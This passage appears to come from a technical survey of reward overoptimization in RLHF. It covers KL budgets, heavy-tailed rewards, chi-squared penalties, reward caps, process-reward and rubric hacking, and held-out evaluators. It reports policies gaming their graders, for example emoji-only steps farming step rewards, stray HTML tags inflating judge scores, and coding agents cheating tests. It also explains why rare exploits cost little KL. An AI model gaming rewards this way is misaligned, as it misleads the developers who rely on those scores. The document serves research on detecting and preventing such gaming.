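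The loss in gold reward is proportionally smaller than the shift in the budget, because the curve is fairly flat at the top. A policy at c times the peak distance keeps a share c(1 − log c) of the peak gain. If the peak is at 106 nats and the developers stop at 35, they get 89% of the peak gain. If the peak is at 35 and they continue to 106, they keep 77%. The whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. So when two fits disagree, the smaller budget is usually the better choice, at least if the law is right and average gold reward is what matters.

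To fit the law, developers also need gold scores from far enough into a run for the curve to bend, because β is hard to estimate from earlier scores. By then they may have seen the peak directly, in which case the law is mainly useful for planning the next run.

Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should move the peak outward. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this k times, assuming that α and β stayed the same and that the distances covered in each round added up. The final gold reward would rise by βd log k, the best total distance would be k times as large, and the corresponding divergence would be k² times as large. They did not test this, and they expected the formula to break down when the rounds became very short.

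### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the peak, but they had no clean law for how. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget in nats.

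They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the starting policy knows nothing about the rewards either. Under these assumptions, no policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than

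σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has one argument for each term in the minimum. For the budget, a standard inequality about KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. It gives no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others is just the mean. The policy therefore can't do better than choose the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data. The best of that many normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

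Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of √2 of this upper limit when K and M are large. The developers compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of the set. The policy then draws about e^K relevant responses from the set and gives the best one. Noisy comparisons change the constants but not the form of the law.

The budget should therefore grow with log M. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more nats (log 2), and ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more. The theorem does not give the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

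The theorem explains why extra divergence stops helping, but not why performance later declines. Once K exceeds the data term, the limit on the gain stays flat. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the average true reward given the data, and optimising it harder does no damage. The decline must therefore come from ways in which real reward models differ from this ideal proxy.

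The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached as they varied the optimization strength.

With the smallest proxy, clean labels and best-of-n sampling, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the √log M curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The paper's abstract gives 97% to 99%, which leaves out the runs with noisy labels.

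This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root. With the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, though the larger proxies favoured the square root. Each fit used only ten proxies, and √log M and log M are almost linearly related over this range.

The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurred, so they test the budget rule only indirectly. The researchers used only best-of-n and *policy tilting*, which reweights sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward to approximate the optimum under a KL penalty. Neither method trains a policy. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 8 nats, and a reinforcement learning run can go far beyond that before it peaks.

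### A similar peak without a reward model

Some methods train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. A coefficient again controls how far the policy moves from it.

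Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that performance with these methods also generally rose with divergence and then fell. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of the coefficient. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

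The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the law. Choosing between the law and the quadratic in d matters little within the range of the data, but they can predict different peaks if developers extrapolate from the early part of a run.

There is no reward model to query here, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference data cover a tiny share of possible responses, and the training loss depends only on those. Suppose the data contain two responses, and each beats the other once. The loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probability of both by the same factor. A policy that splits its probability between them in their original ratio meets this condition, but so does one that lowers both equally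 and puts almost everything on a third response that nobody has rated. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the need to limit how far a policy moves.

### What a nat can pay for

The same KL budget does not suit different optimization methods, because KL divergence does not measure how much a policy has exploited its grader. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same point, both while gold reward was rising and after it began to fall. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A budget measured with best-of-n would therefore stop a reinforcement learning run much too early. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL.

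Harmless changes can use up a KL budget. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Sure" and the rest with "Certainly", and the trained policy always opens with "Sure". This change adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence without affecting quality.

A narrow exploit can cost much less. Suppose the reference policy produces some exploit once in a million responses, and the trained policy produces it once in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

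0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log 0.99

or about 0.08 nats. The policy uses the exploit 10,000 times as often as before, yet the divergence is less than a fiftieth of what the change of greeting cost. If the exploit deletes a user's files, one response in a hundred is far too many. Averaging over prompts can hide an exploit in the same way, because a policy that cheats only on a few kinds of task adds little to the average.

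A tight KL budget can make a policy rely more on crude features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted the change in its probability after DPO training better in small models than in large ones, and better under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight budget relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred responses. Developers should therefore check for crude signs of hacking, such as growing length, even when the divergence is low.

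### When the reward has a heavy tail

The narrow exploit above adds little KL, but it also raises the average reward only slightly if the reward has a low ceiling. When rewards can be extremely large, a policy can get a high average reward from very rare responses while adding almost no KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

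The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. If the reference policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. These responses score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The divergence is roughly

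(c/t) log [(c/t) / P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is the reference policy's chance of exceeding the threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose that chance is 1/t³ and the policy has to raise its average reward by 10 points. With a threshold t of 1,000, it must produce high-scoring responses 1% of the time, which moves it 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, it must produce them once in 100,000 responses, which moves it only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^−t instead, which is a light tail, the policy would have to move about 10 nats at either threshold.

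This argument assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is true of most preference training, but it does not assume that error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the policy gets no better by also assuming that true quality is light-tailed. In that case a policy very close to the reference can't have much higher average quality, so nearly all the extra reward must be error.

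They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But independence fails easily. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

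The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. A run with a KL penalty may instead move far from the reference policy and improve. Kwa and colleagues worry more about a fixed KL limit, or a controller that holds the KL at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues use. Improving answers and exploiting the reward then both use up the same limited KL. If rare exploits already supply most of the reward, the policy can gain more reward by making them more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse than by using the exploits less often.

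Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with seven billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, though a chat model's responses are a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

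The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might find worse cases, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

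Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that large errors tend to occur on bad responses. Their theorem matters more for rewards with no natural upper limit, such as trading profits. It doesn't apply to a verifier that returns only pass or fail, since no response can score above a pass.

### Simple habits that fit within a small budget

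A reference policy is usually trained to imitate people, but a small divergence from that policy does not guarantee a small divergence from the people. Suppose the trained policy is identical to the reference policy, and both take some action one time in a thousand that the people never take. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0 nats, but the trained policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

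Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap gets worse in unfamiliar situations. Their theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of how the people it imitates behave, and gives shorter explanations more weight. Each explanation has a slightly longer version in which the people behave the same way until some new event happens, and then pursue maximum reward. Both versions fit the data equally well until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can reduce the weight of the longer one relative to the shorter.

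The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the switch, and a trained policy can exploit that. The policy's total divergence from the imitator after the event is at most proportional to the length of a program. That program consists of a fixed amount of code plus descriptions of the event, the reward function, and a number that depends on the target reward and the history so far. If these descriptions are short, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can fit within a small KL budget, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way.

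More training data makes simple new events rarer, but only very slowly. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their policy played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores.

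They first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty, but it was either too weak to matter once the policy had found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the policy never started learning. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the policy switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability, so each further empty turn added very little KL. With 10 nats, almost the whole budget still went toward silence, but the policy could not sustain it reliably.

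GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of transcript pairs, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always show a behaviour that the reference policy shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. If they are right, the policy had moved further from real teachers than its divergence from Mixtral suggested.

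Conversation length also matters. When the researchers kept the total budget fixed and made conversations longer, the average divergence per token fell. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and became more frequent with a 20-nat budget. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token, which would look small on a training chart. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence of a response or conversation, because a policy that diverges once to start a bad habit can continue it with little further divergence, which lowers the per-token average.

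The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and three usable runs at 10. It also left out the theorem's claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. Silence was simple, but not because it was the best strategy for this reward. The runs do show that a policy can push an ordinary language model into a simple, unwanted pattern with little KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the people. When the plausible models disagree too much, the system would have to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model, although a group of separately trained models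 might approximate it.

### Measuring distance with chi-squared

KL divergence charges little for a rare exploit because it averages the *logarithm* of how much more likely each response has become. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = average over the policy's responses of [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]

The two measures rank the earlier examples very differently.

| Change in the policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
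|---|---|---|
| Opening every answer with a greeting used 1% of the time | 4.6 | 99 |
| Raising an exploit from one in a million to one in a hundred | 0.08 | 100 |
| Heavy-tailed reward with a threshold of 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 |

Chi-squared divergence penalizes the rare exploit and the heavy-tail trick far more than KL does. But it penalizes the harmless greeting about as much as the exploit, so it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones either.

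Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason to use it. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

If r = 0.9 and χ² = 100, the proxy reward must rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. A smaller rise may still come with a true improvement. Developers rarely know r, but they could estimate it by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's responses.

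Here χ² compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there. Comparing occupancy instead of actions alone matters when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing occupancy therefore gives a large penalty where penalizing only actions gives a small one. The two penalties are the same when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt.

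Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four realistic settings where the proxy was known to be hackable. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an unpenalised policy blocked the on-ramps so highway cars could go faster. The preference-training setting used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better, so −1.15 is better than −1.33.

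| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Preference training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

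Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the pandemic and glucose settings, a KL penalty on actions barely improved on the reference policy, whereas occupancy penalties produced clear improvements. In the glucose setting, nearly all of the gain came from moving the KL penalty from actions to occupancy. In the pandemic setting, that change and the further change from KL to chi-squared on occupancy contributed about equally.

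KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic setting, at −10.24 against −10.68, when the researchers compared only the situations visited and not the actions taken in them. In preference training, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for replacing KL in ordinary chat training.

The table also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more when the true reward is unknown. Occupancy penalties are harder to apply, though, because the trainer can't calculate them directly and has to train a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter for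 language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but they tested it only in the simulations.

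## Capping and bounding the reward

KL penalties and budgets limit how far the policy moves. A cap limits how much reward it can gain by moving. The simplest cap is a fixed ceiling c, which replaces the proxy reward r with

min(r, c)

If a good answer and an exploit both reach the reward cap, their relative odds under the closed form for π* are the same as under the reference policy, however high the exploit's raw score is.

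A ceiling also removes the heavy tail that can make a KL penalty useless. In the earlier example with a 1/t³ tail, a policy could raise its average reward by 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With a ceiling of 20, the same gain would require responses at the ceiling about half the time, which takes about 3.8 nats.

### A group that has nearly reached the top

Suppose that late in a run a judge gives seven responses a score of 0.90 and one a score of 0.92. The mean is 0.9025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066, so the group-relative advantage of the best response is 0.0175/0.0066, or about +2.65. A single correct solution among seven failures gets the same advantage. The extra 0.02 might come from a better answer, from noise, or from a phrase that happens to raise the judge's score.

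| Rewards in the group | Top response's advantage, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1, seven at 0 | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| One at 0.92, seven at 0.90 | +2.65 | +0.0175 |
| The same, all divided by ten | +2.65 | +0.00175 |
| The same, with a ceiling at 0.91 | +2.65 | +0.00875 |
| The same, with a ceiling at 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

When training divides rewards by their standard deviation, shrinking every reward by the same factor has almost no effect, because the standard deviation shrinks too. Extreme shrinking would have an effect, because trainers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This normalization may be why, in runs with a deliberately hackable bonus, the size of the bonus barely changed how fast hacking spread once it had begun.

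In this group, a ceiling at 0.90 works because it makes the scores equal. A slightly higher ceiling, at 0.91, halves the gap, but the division then restores the full advantage, as if there were no ceiling.

With the ceiling, the policy still learns to avoid worse answers. If one of the seven scored 0.80 instead of 0.90, the uncapped advantages would be about +0.87 for the top response, +0.29 for each of the six at 0.90 and −2.60 for the weak one. With the ceiling at 0.90, the weak one gets −2.65 and the other seven each get +0.38, so training no longer favours the 0.92 response over the six at 0.90.

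Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a response that scores 0.02 above the rest of its group gets an advantage 50 times smaller than that of a success among failures. The size of reward differences and the scale of the rewards then matter again. A trick that earns an extra 0.02 in every group still gets a small advantage, so it can still spread, but more slowly.

The optimizer may also cancel part of this protection. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If the rewards within nearly all groups differ by only 0.02 late in a run, Adam will gradually scale the updates back up. Dropping the per-group division therefore helps most when other groups in the batch still contain large reward differences, or when a KL term in the loss is strong enough to outweigh the small differences.

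### A smooth bound

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested hard ceilings and smoother bounds on the reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples from a preference dataset. Their reward model chose the better response in about 70% of test pairs. To estimate true performance, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the policy's answers with those of the starting model.

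Lowering a hard ceiling on the reward reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

The method they recommend, Preference as Reward, subtracts the score of a reference policy's response to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid:

R = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and σ of the difference between two scores estimates the probability that people prefer the first response. R therefore estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference response. R starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the sigmoid flattens as R approaches 1. Fu and colleagues averaged R over ten reference responses per prompt, but using one worked about as well. The sigmoid did much worse when they didn't subtract the reference score.

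The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rates are adjusted for length and measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of ten.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.6 | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.5 | 3,183 |
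| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.9 | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 5.1 | 1,207 |

Clipping around the running mean probably failed because the mean rose as responses scored higher, which raised the limit too. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also depends on the policy's own scores, and the win rate declined when Fu and colleagues trained with it for a second pass. Preference as Reward stayed fairly stable, perhaps because its reference responses don't change during the run.

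The researchers also found that the reward model's estimated preference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that, which suggests where a ceiling should go. An estimate of 0.8 means a score about 1.4 points above the reference response's. At that point the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, and the slope doesn't fall below a tenth of the maximum until the estimate passes 0.97. The policy therefore still has a substantial incentive to raise its score in the range where the reward model is less reliable. A hard ceiling 1.4 points above the reference score would remove that incentive, but would also stop the policy from learning from real improvements above that level.

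Preference as Reward did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

The benefit was also smaller with GRPO. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the raw reward, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With Preference as Reward, the proxy reward and the win rate still diverged, but the win rate ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward gave a slightly higher win rate than Preference as Reward, 0.84 against 0.81.

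Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make this prediction harder and can cause erratic updates. GRPO has no critic, so it benefits less from a bounded reward.

Group normalization may be another reason. If seven responses score 5 points above the reference and one scores 6, the sigmoid shrinks the gap from 1 to about 0.004, but dividing by the standard deviation restores the top response's advantage to +2.65. The same happens with any increasing function when a group has only two different scores. With three or more, the sigmoid can change the relative advantages, but only a hard ceiling produces exact ties.

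All these experiments used dialogue data, so they don't show how well a sigmoid would work in reasoning training.

### Rewards that add up over steps

Capping each score does not cap the total if a response can earn any number of scores. *Process reward models* create this problem because they score every step of a solution. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores to a reward for correct answers when training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The policy learned to end its solutions with steps that contained a single word or an emoji. These empty steps scored about 0.12 to 0.20 each, but one solution accumulated 146 points, while a correct answer was worth 5.

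The researchers tried two ways to bound the total. *Clip* replaces the score r_k of step k with

min(r_k − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold η gets zero reward, and a step that scores below it gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. With η = 0.9, for example, an empty step that scores 0.13 gets a reward of −0.77 instead of 0.13. The total reward therefore can't exceed zero, however many steps there are.

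Gao, Xu and colleagues advise choosing η so that most steps get zero and only poor ones get a penalty. Developers could estimate η from step scores on the starting model's solutions. They wouldn't need to know where true performance peaks, because the reward for correct answers still drives learning.

*Delta* replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

r_k − r_(k+1)

The second-to-last step keeps its own score and the last gets zero. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their new rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

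| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test set (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| With standardised step scores, after two passes | 29.66 |
| With standardised step scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse, whereas both bounds prevented it. Adding bounded step scores improved results only slightly over rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, both bounds together raised MATH accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the models sampled their answers at random. When the models always chose the most likely token, the gains were mostly under a point, and one model did slightly worse.

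### Holding each reward at a target

When a reward combines several measures, a cap on their sum doesn't stop one from rising at the expense of another. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave each measure its own target. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as a proxy for true performance.

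The researchers define a reward's *proxy point* as the value at which true performance peaks. To find these points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and recorded the reward value at which the evaluation score began to fall. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. Because the rewards were correlated, the surface peaked at different values from those found separately, and targets taken from the surface worked better.

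Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each average reward v_i at its target θ_i. The policy maximises

−KL(π‖π_ref) + Σ ξ_i (v_i − θ_i)

where the trainer adjusts each weight ξ_i during the run. If a reward is below its target, its weight rises. If the reward goes above the target, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. Ziegler and colleagues' controller holds the KL divergence at a target and lets the reward rise. Here the reward has the target, so the policy doesn't use up spare KL once it gets there.

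This method produced higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that required each reward to be at least its target did nearly as well, but the intent reward drifted past its target. The version most like an ordinary ceiling maximised the combined reward with an upper limit on each part. It did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation.

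The targets had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers set them 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When the targets were 10% too high, the policy kept increasing the rewards past the point where this was useful, and performance suffered.

Finding good targets took ten training runs. The researchers also tried adjusting the targets within a single run of twice the normal length, using the Nelder–Mead search algorithm and occasional checks of the evaluation score. This worked well, but they caution that few combinations of targets were achievable in their task, so the search may have started close to a good one. Both approaches need some access to true performance.

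*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to a single reward model. It finds the proxy point by comparing unpenalised runs with a gold model, repeats this several times, and uses the most conservative value. This makes the target less likely to be too high but more likely to be too low.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar problem for best-of-n sampling and related methods, which choose among finished responses. It proves that expected true reward has at most one peak under these methods. Developers can therefore look for the point where more optimization stops helping, but they need a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to do so.

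A proxy point may also shift when the training method changes. Moskovitz and colleagues measured their proxy points without a KL penalty, then used them in runs that kept the policy close to its reference. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one at the same gold reward. A target from an unpenalised run might therefore be too low for a penalised one. These targets also apply to average scores, so a policy can meet them while some of its responses score far too high.

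### Bounded scores in rubric and reasoning training

Rubric and judge scores usually have a maximum already, but recent experiments show that this doesn't prevent hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model graded solutions to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to get higher scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags.

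*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with rubric scores between 0 and 1. The study trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The training reward kept rising after the score from a panel of three stronger models had levelled off. Early in the run, the whole panel rejected 39% of the rubric criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. By the end it rejected 65%, so a maximum score of 1 still left plenty of room for hacking to grow.

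Some bounds never take effect at all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard rubric reward as

R = (total weight of criteria met) / (total positive weight)

clipped to between 0 and 1. Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights. The numerator can never exceed the total positive weight, so the upper limit never changes a score. The lower limit can, because it gives a response zero however far its penalties outweigh its merits.

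Developers would have to set the ceiling below the maximum reward to remove the incentive to hack, and the right level may differ between prompts. A ceiling of 0.90 would stop useful learning on an easy question where honest answers might reach 1.0, but would leave plenty of reward for exploits on a hard one where honest answers might stop at 0.60. Measuring rewards relative to a reference response, as Preference as Reward does, allows for some of this variation, but it doesn't show how much better than the reference an honest answer could be.

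A reward ceiling can make two responses score equally but can't reverse their order, so it can't fully correct a rubric that ranks a bad answer above a good one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the correct diagnosis and 1 point for each of six easier criteria, for a total of 10. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets all the easier criteria scores 0.6, while one with only the correct diagnosis scores 0.4. A ceiling of 0.4 gives both answers the same score, but no ceiling ranks the correct diagnosis higher.

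*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random selection of the rubric's criteria, leaving the rubric and its scale unchanged. It responds to overoptimization of rubric rewards, which appeared when the policy was tested outside its training domain.

Capping the reward does not help with pass-or-fail tests. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A cap leaves those scores equal. The exploit also keeps its full advantage over honest attempts that fail, because lowering the reward for every pass only rescales the group's rewards.

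Developers who can recognise a particular exploit can set a lower ceiling for only the responses that use it. *AgentTune* (2026), a software toolkit for training agents that use tools, limits a judge's score to 0.2 if an answer has no words in common with the documents the agent retrieved. If seven grounded answers score 0.90 and an invented one scores 0.95, the limit changes the invented answer's advantage from +2.65 to −2.65. A ceiling on all responses could not reverse the ranking in this way, but an invented answer could easily evade the check by including a word from the documents.

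## Held-out evaluators: which measures reveal the divergence

Reward ceilings, targets and KL budgets work better when developers know where true performance peaks. The training reward doesn't show this, so they need a *held-out evaluator*, a grader whose scores never become the training reward. How much the evaluator reveals depends on what it shares with the verifier. Developers can change the prompts, the grader or the criteria, and each change exposes a different problem.

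| Evaluation | What it can expose | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same grader | Memorised answers | Every flaw in the grader |
| New prompts, different grader, same criteria | Verifier errors that the new grader doesn't make | Errors that both graders make, and anything the criteria leave out |
| New prompts, judged without those criteria | Qualities that the criteria leave out | Errors that the new judge makes too |

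Suppose the average score rises by 0.20 on the training prompts, by 0.18 on new prompts with the same verifier, and by 0.08 when a stronger model grades the answers to those new prompts with the same rubric. People who compare the answers without the rubric see no improvement. Memorisation explains 0.02 of the gain, and verifier errors explain another 0.10. The remaining 0.08 comes from errors that both graders make, or from meeting the rubric in ways that don't improve the answers.

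### New prompts and hidden tests

Testing on new prompts with the same grader takes the least effort of these evaluations, but its results are the easiest to misread. In Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control experiment, for example, the padded explanations also earned high scores on requests the policy had not been trained on.

In programming, developers can change the grader without changing the specification by keeping some tests hidden. A solution that only prints the answers to the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, found no outright hack that passed every test on problems with a clear specification. That result excludes heuristic solutions, which sometimes passed because the hidden tests didn't cover enough of the program's behaviour. Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests, so checking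 only passing solutions would miss them. *EvilGenie* suggests using hidden tests as a first filter, which takes little compute and leaves fewer solutions for a language-model judge to read.

### Reward models trained on separate data

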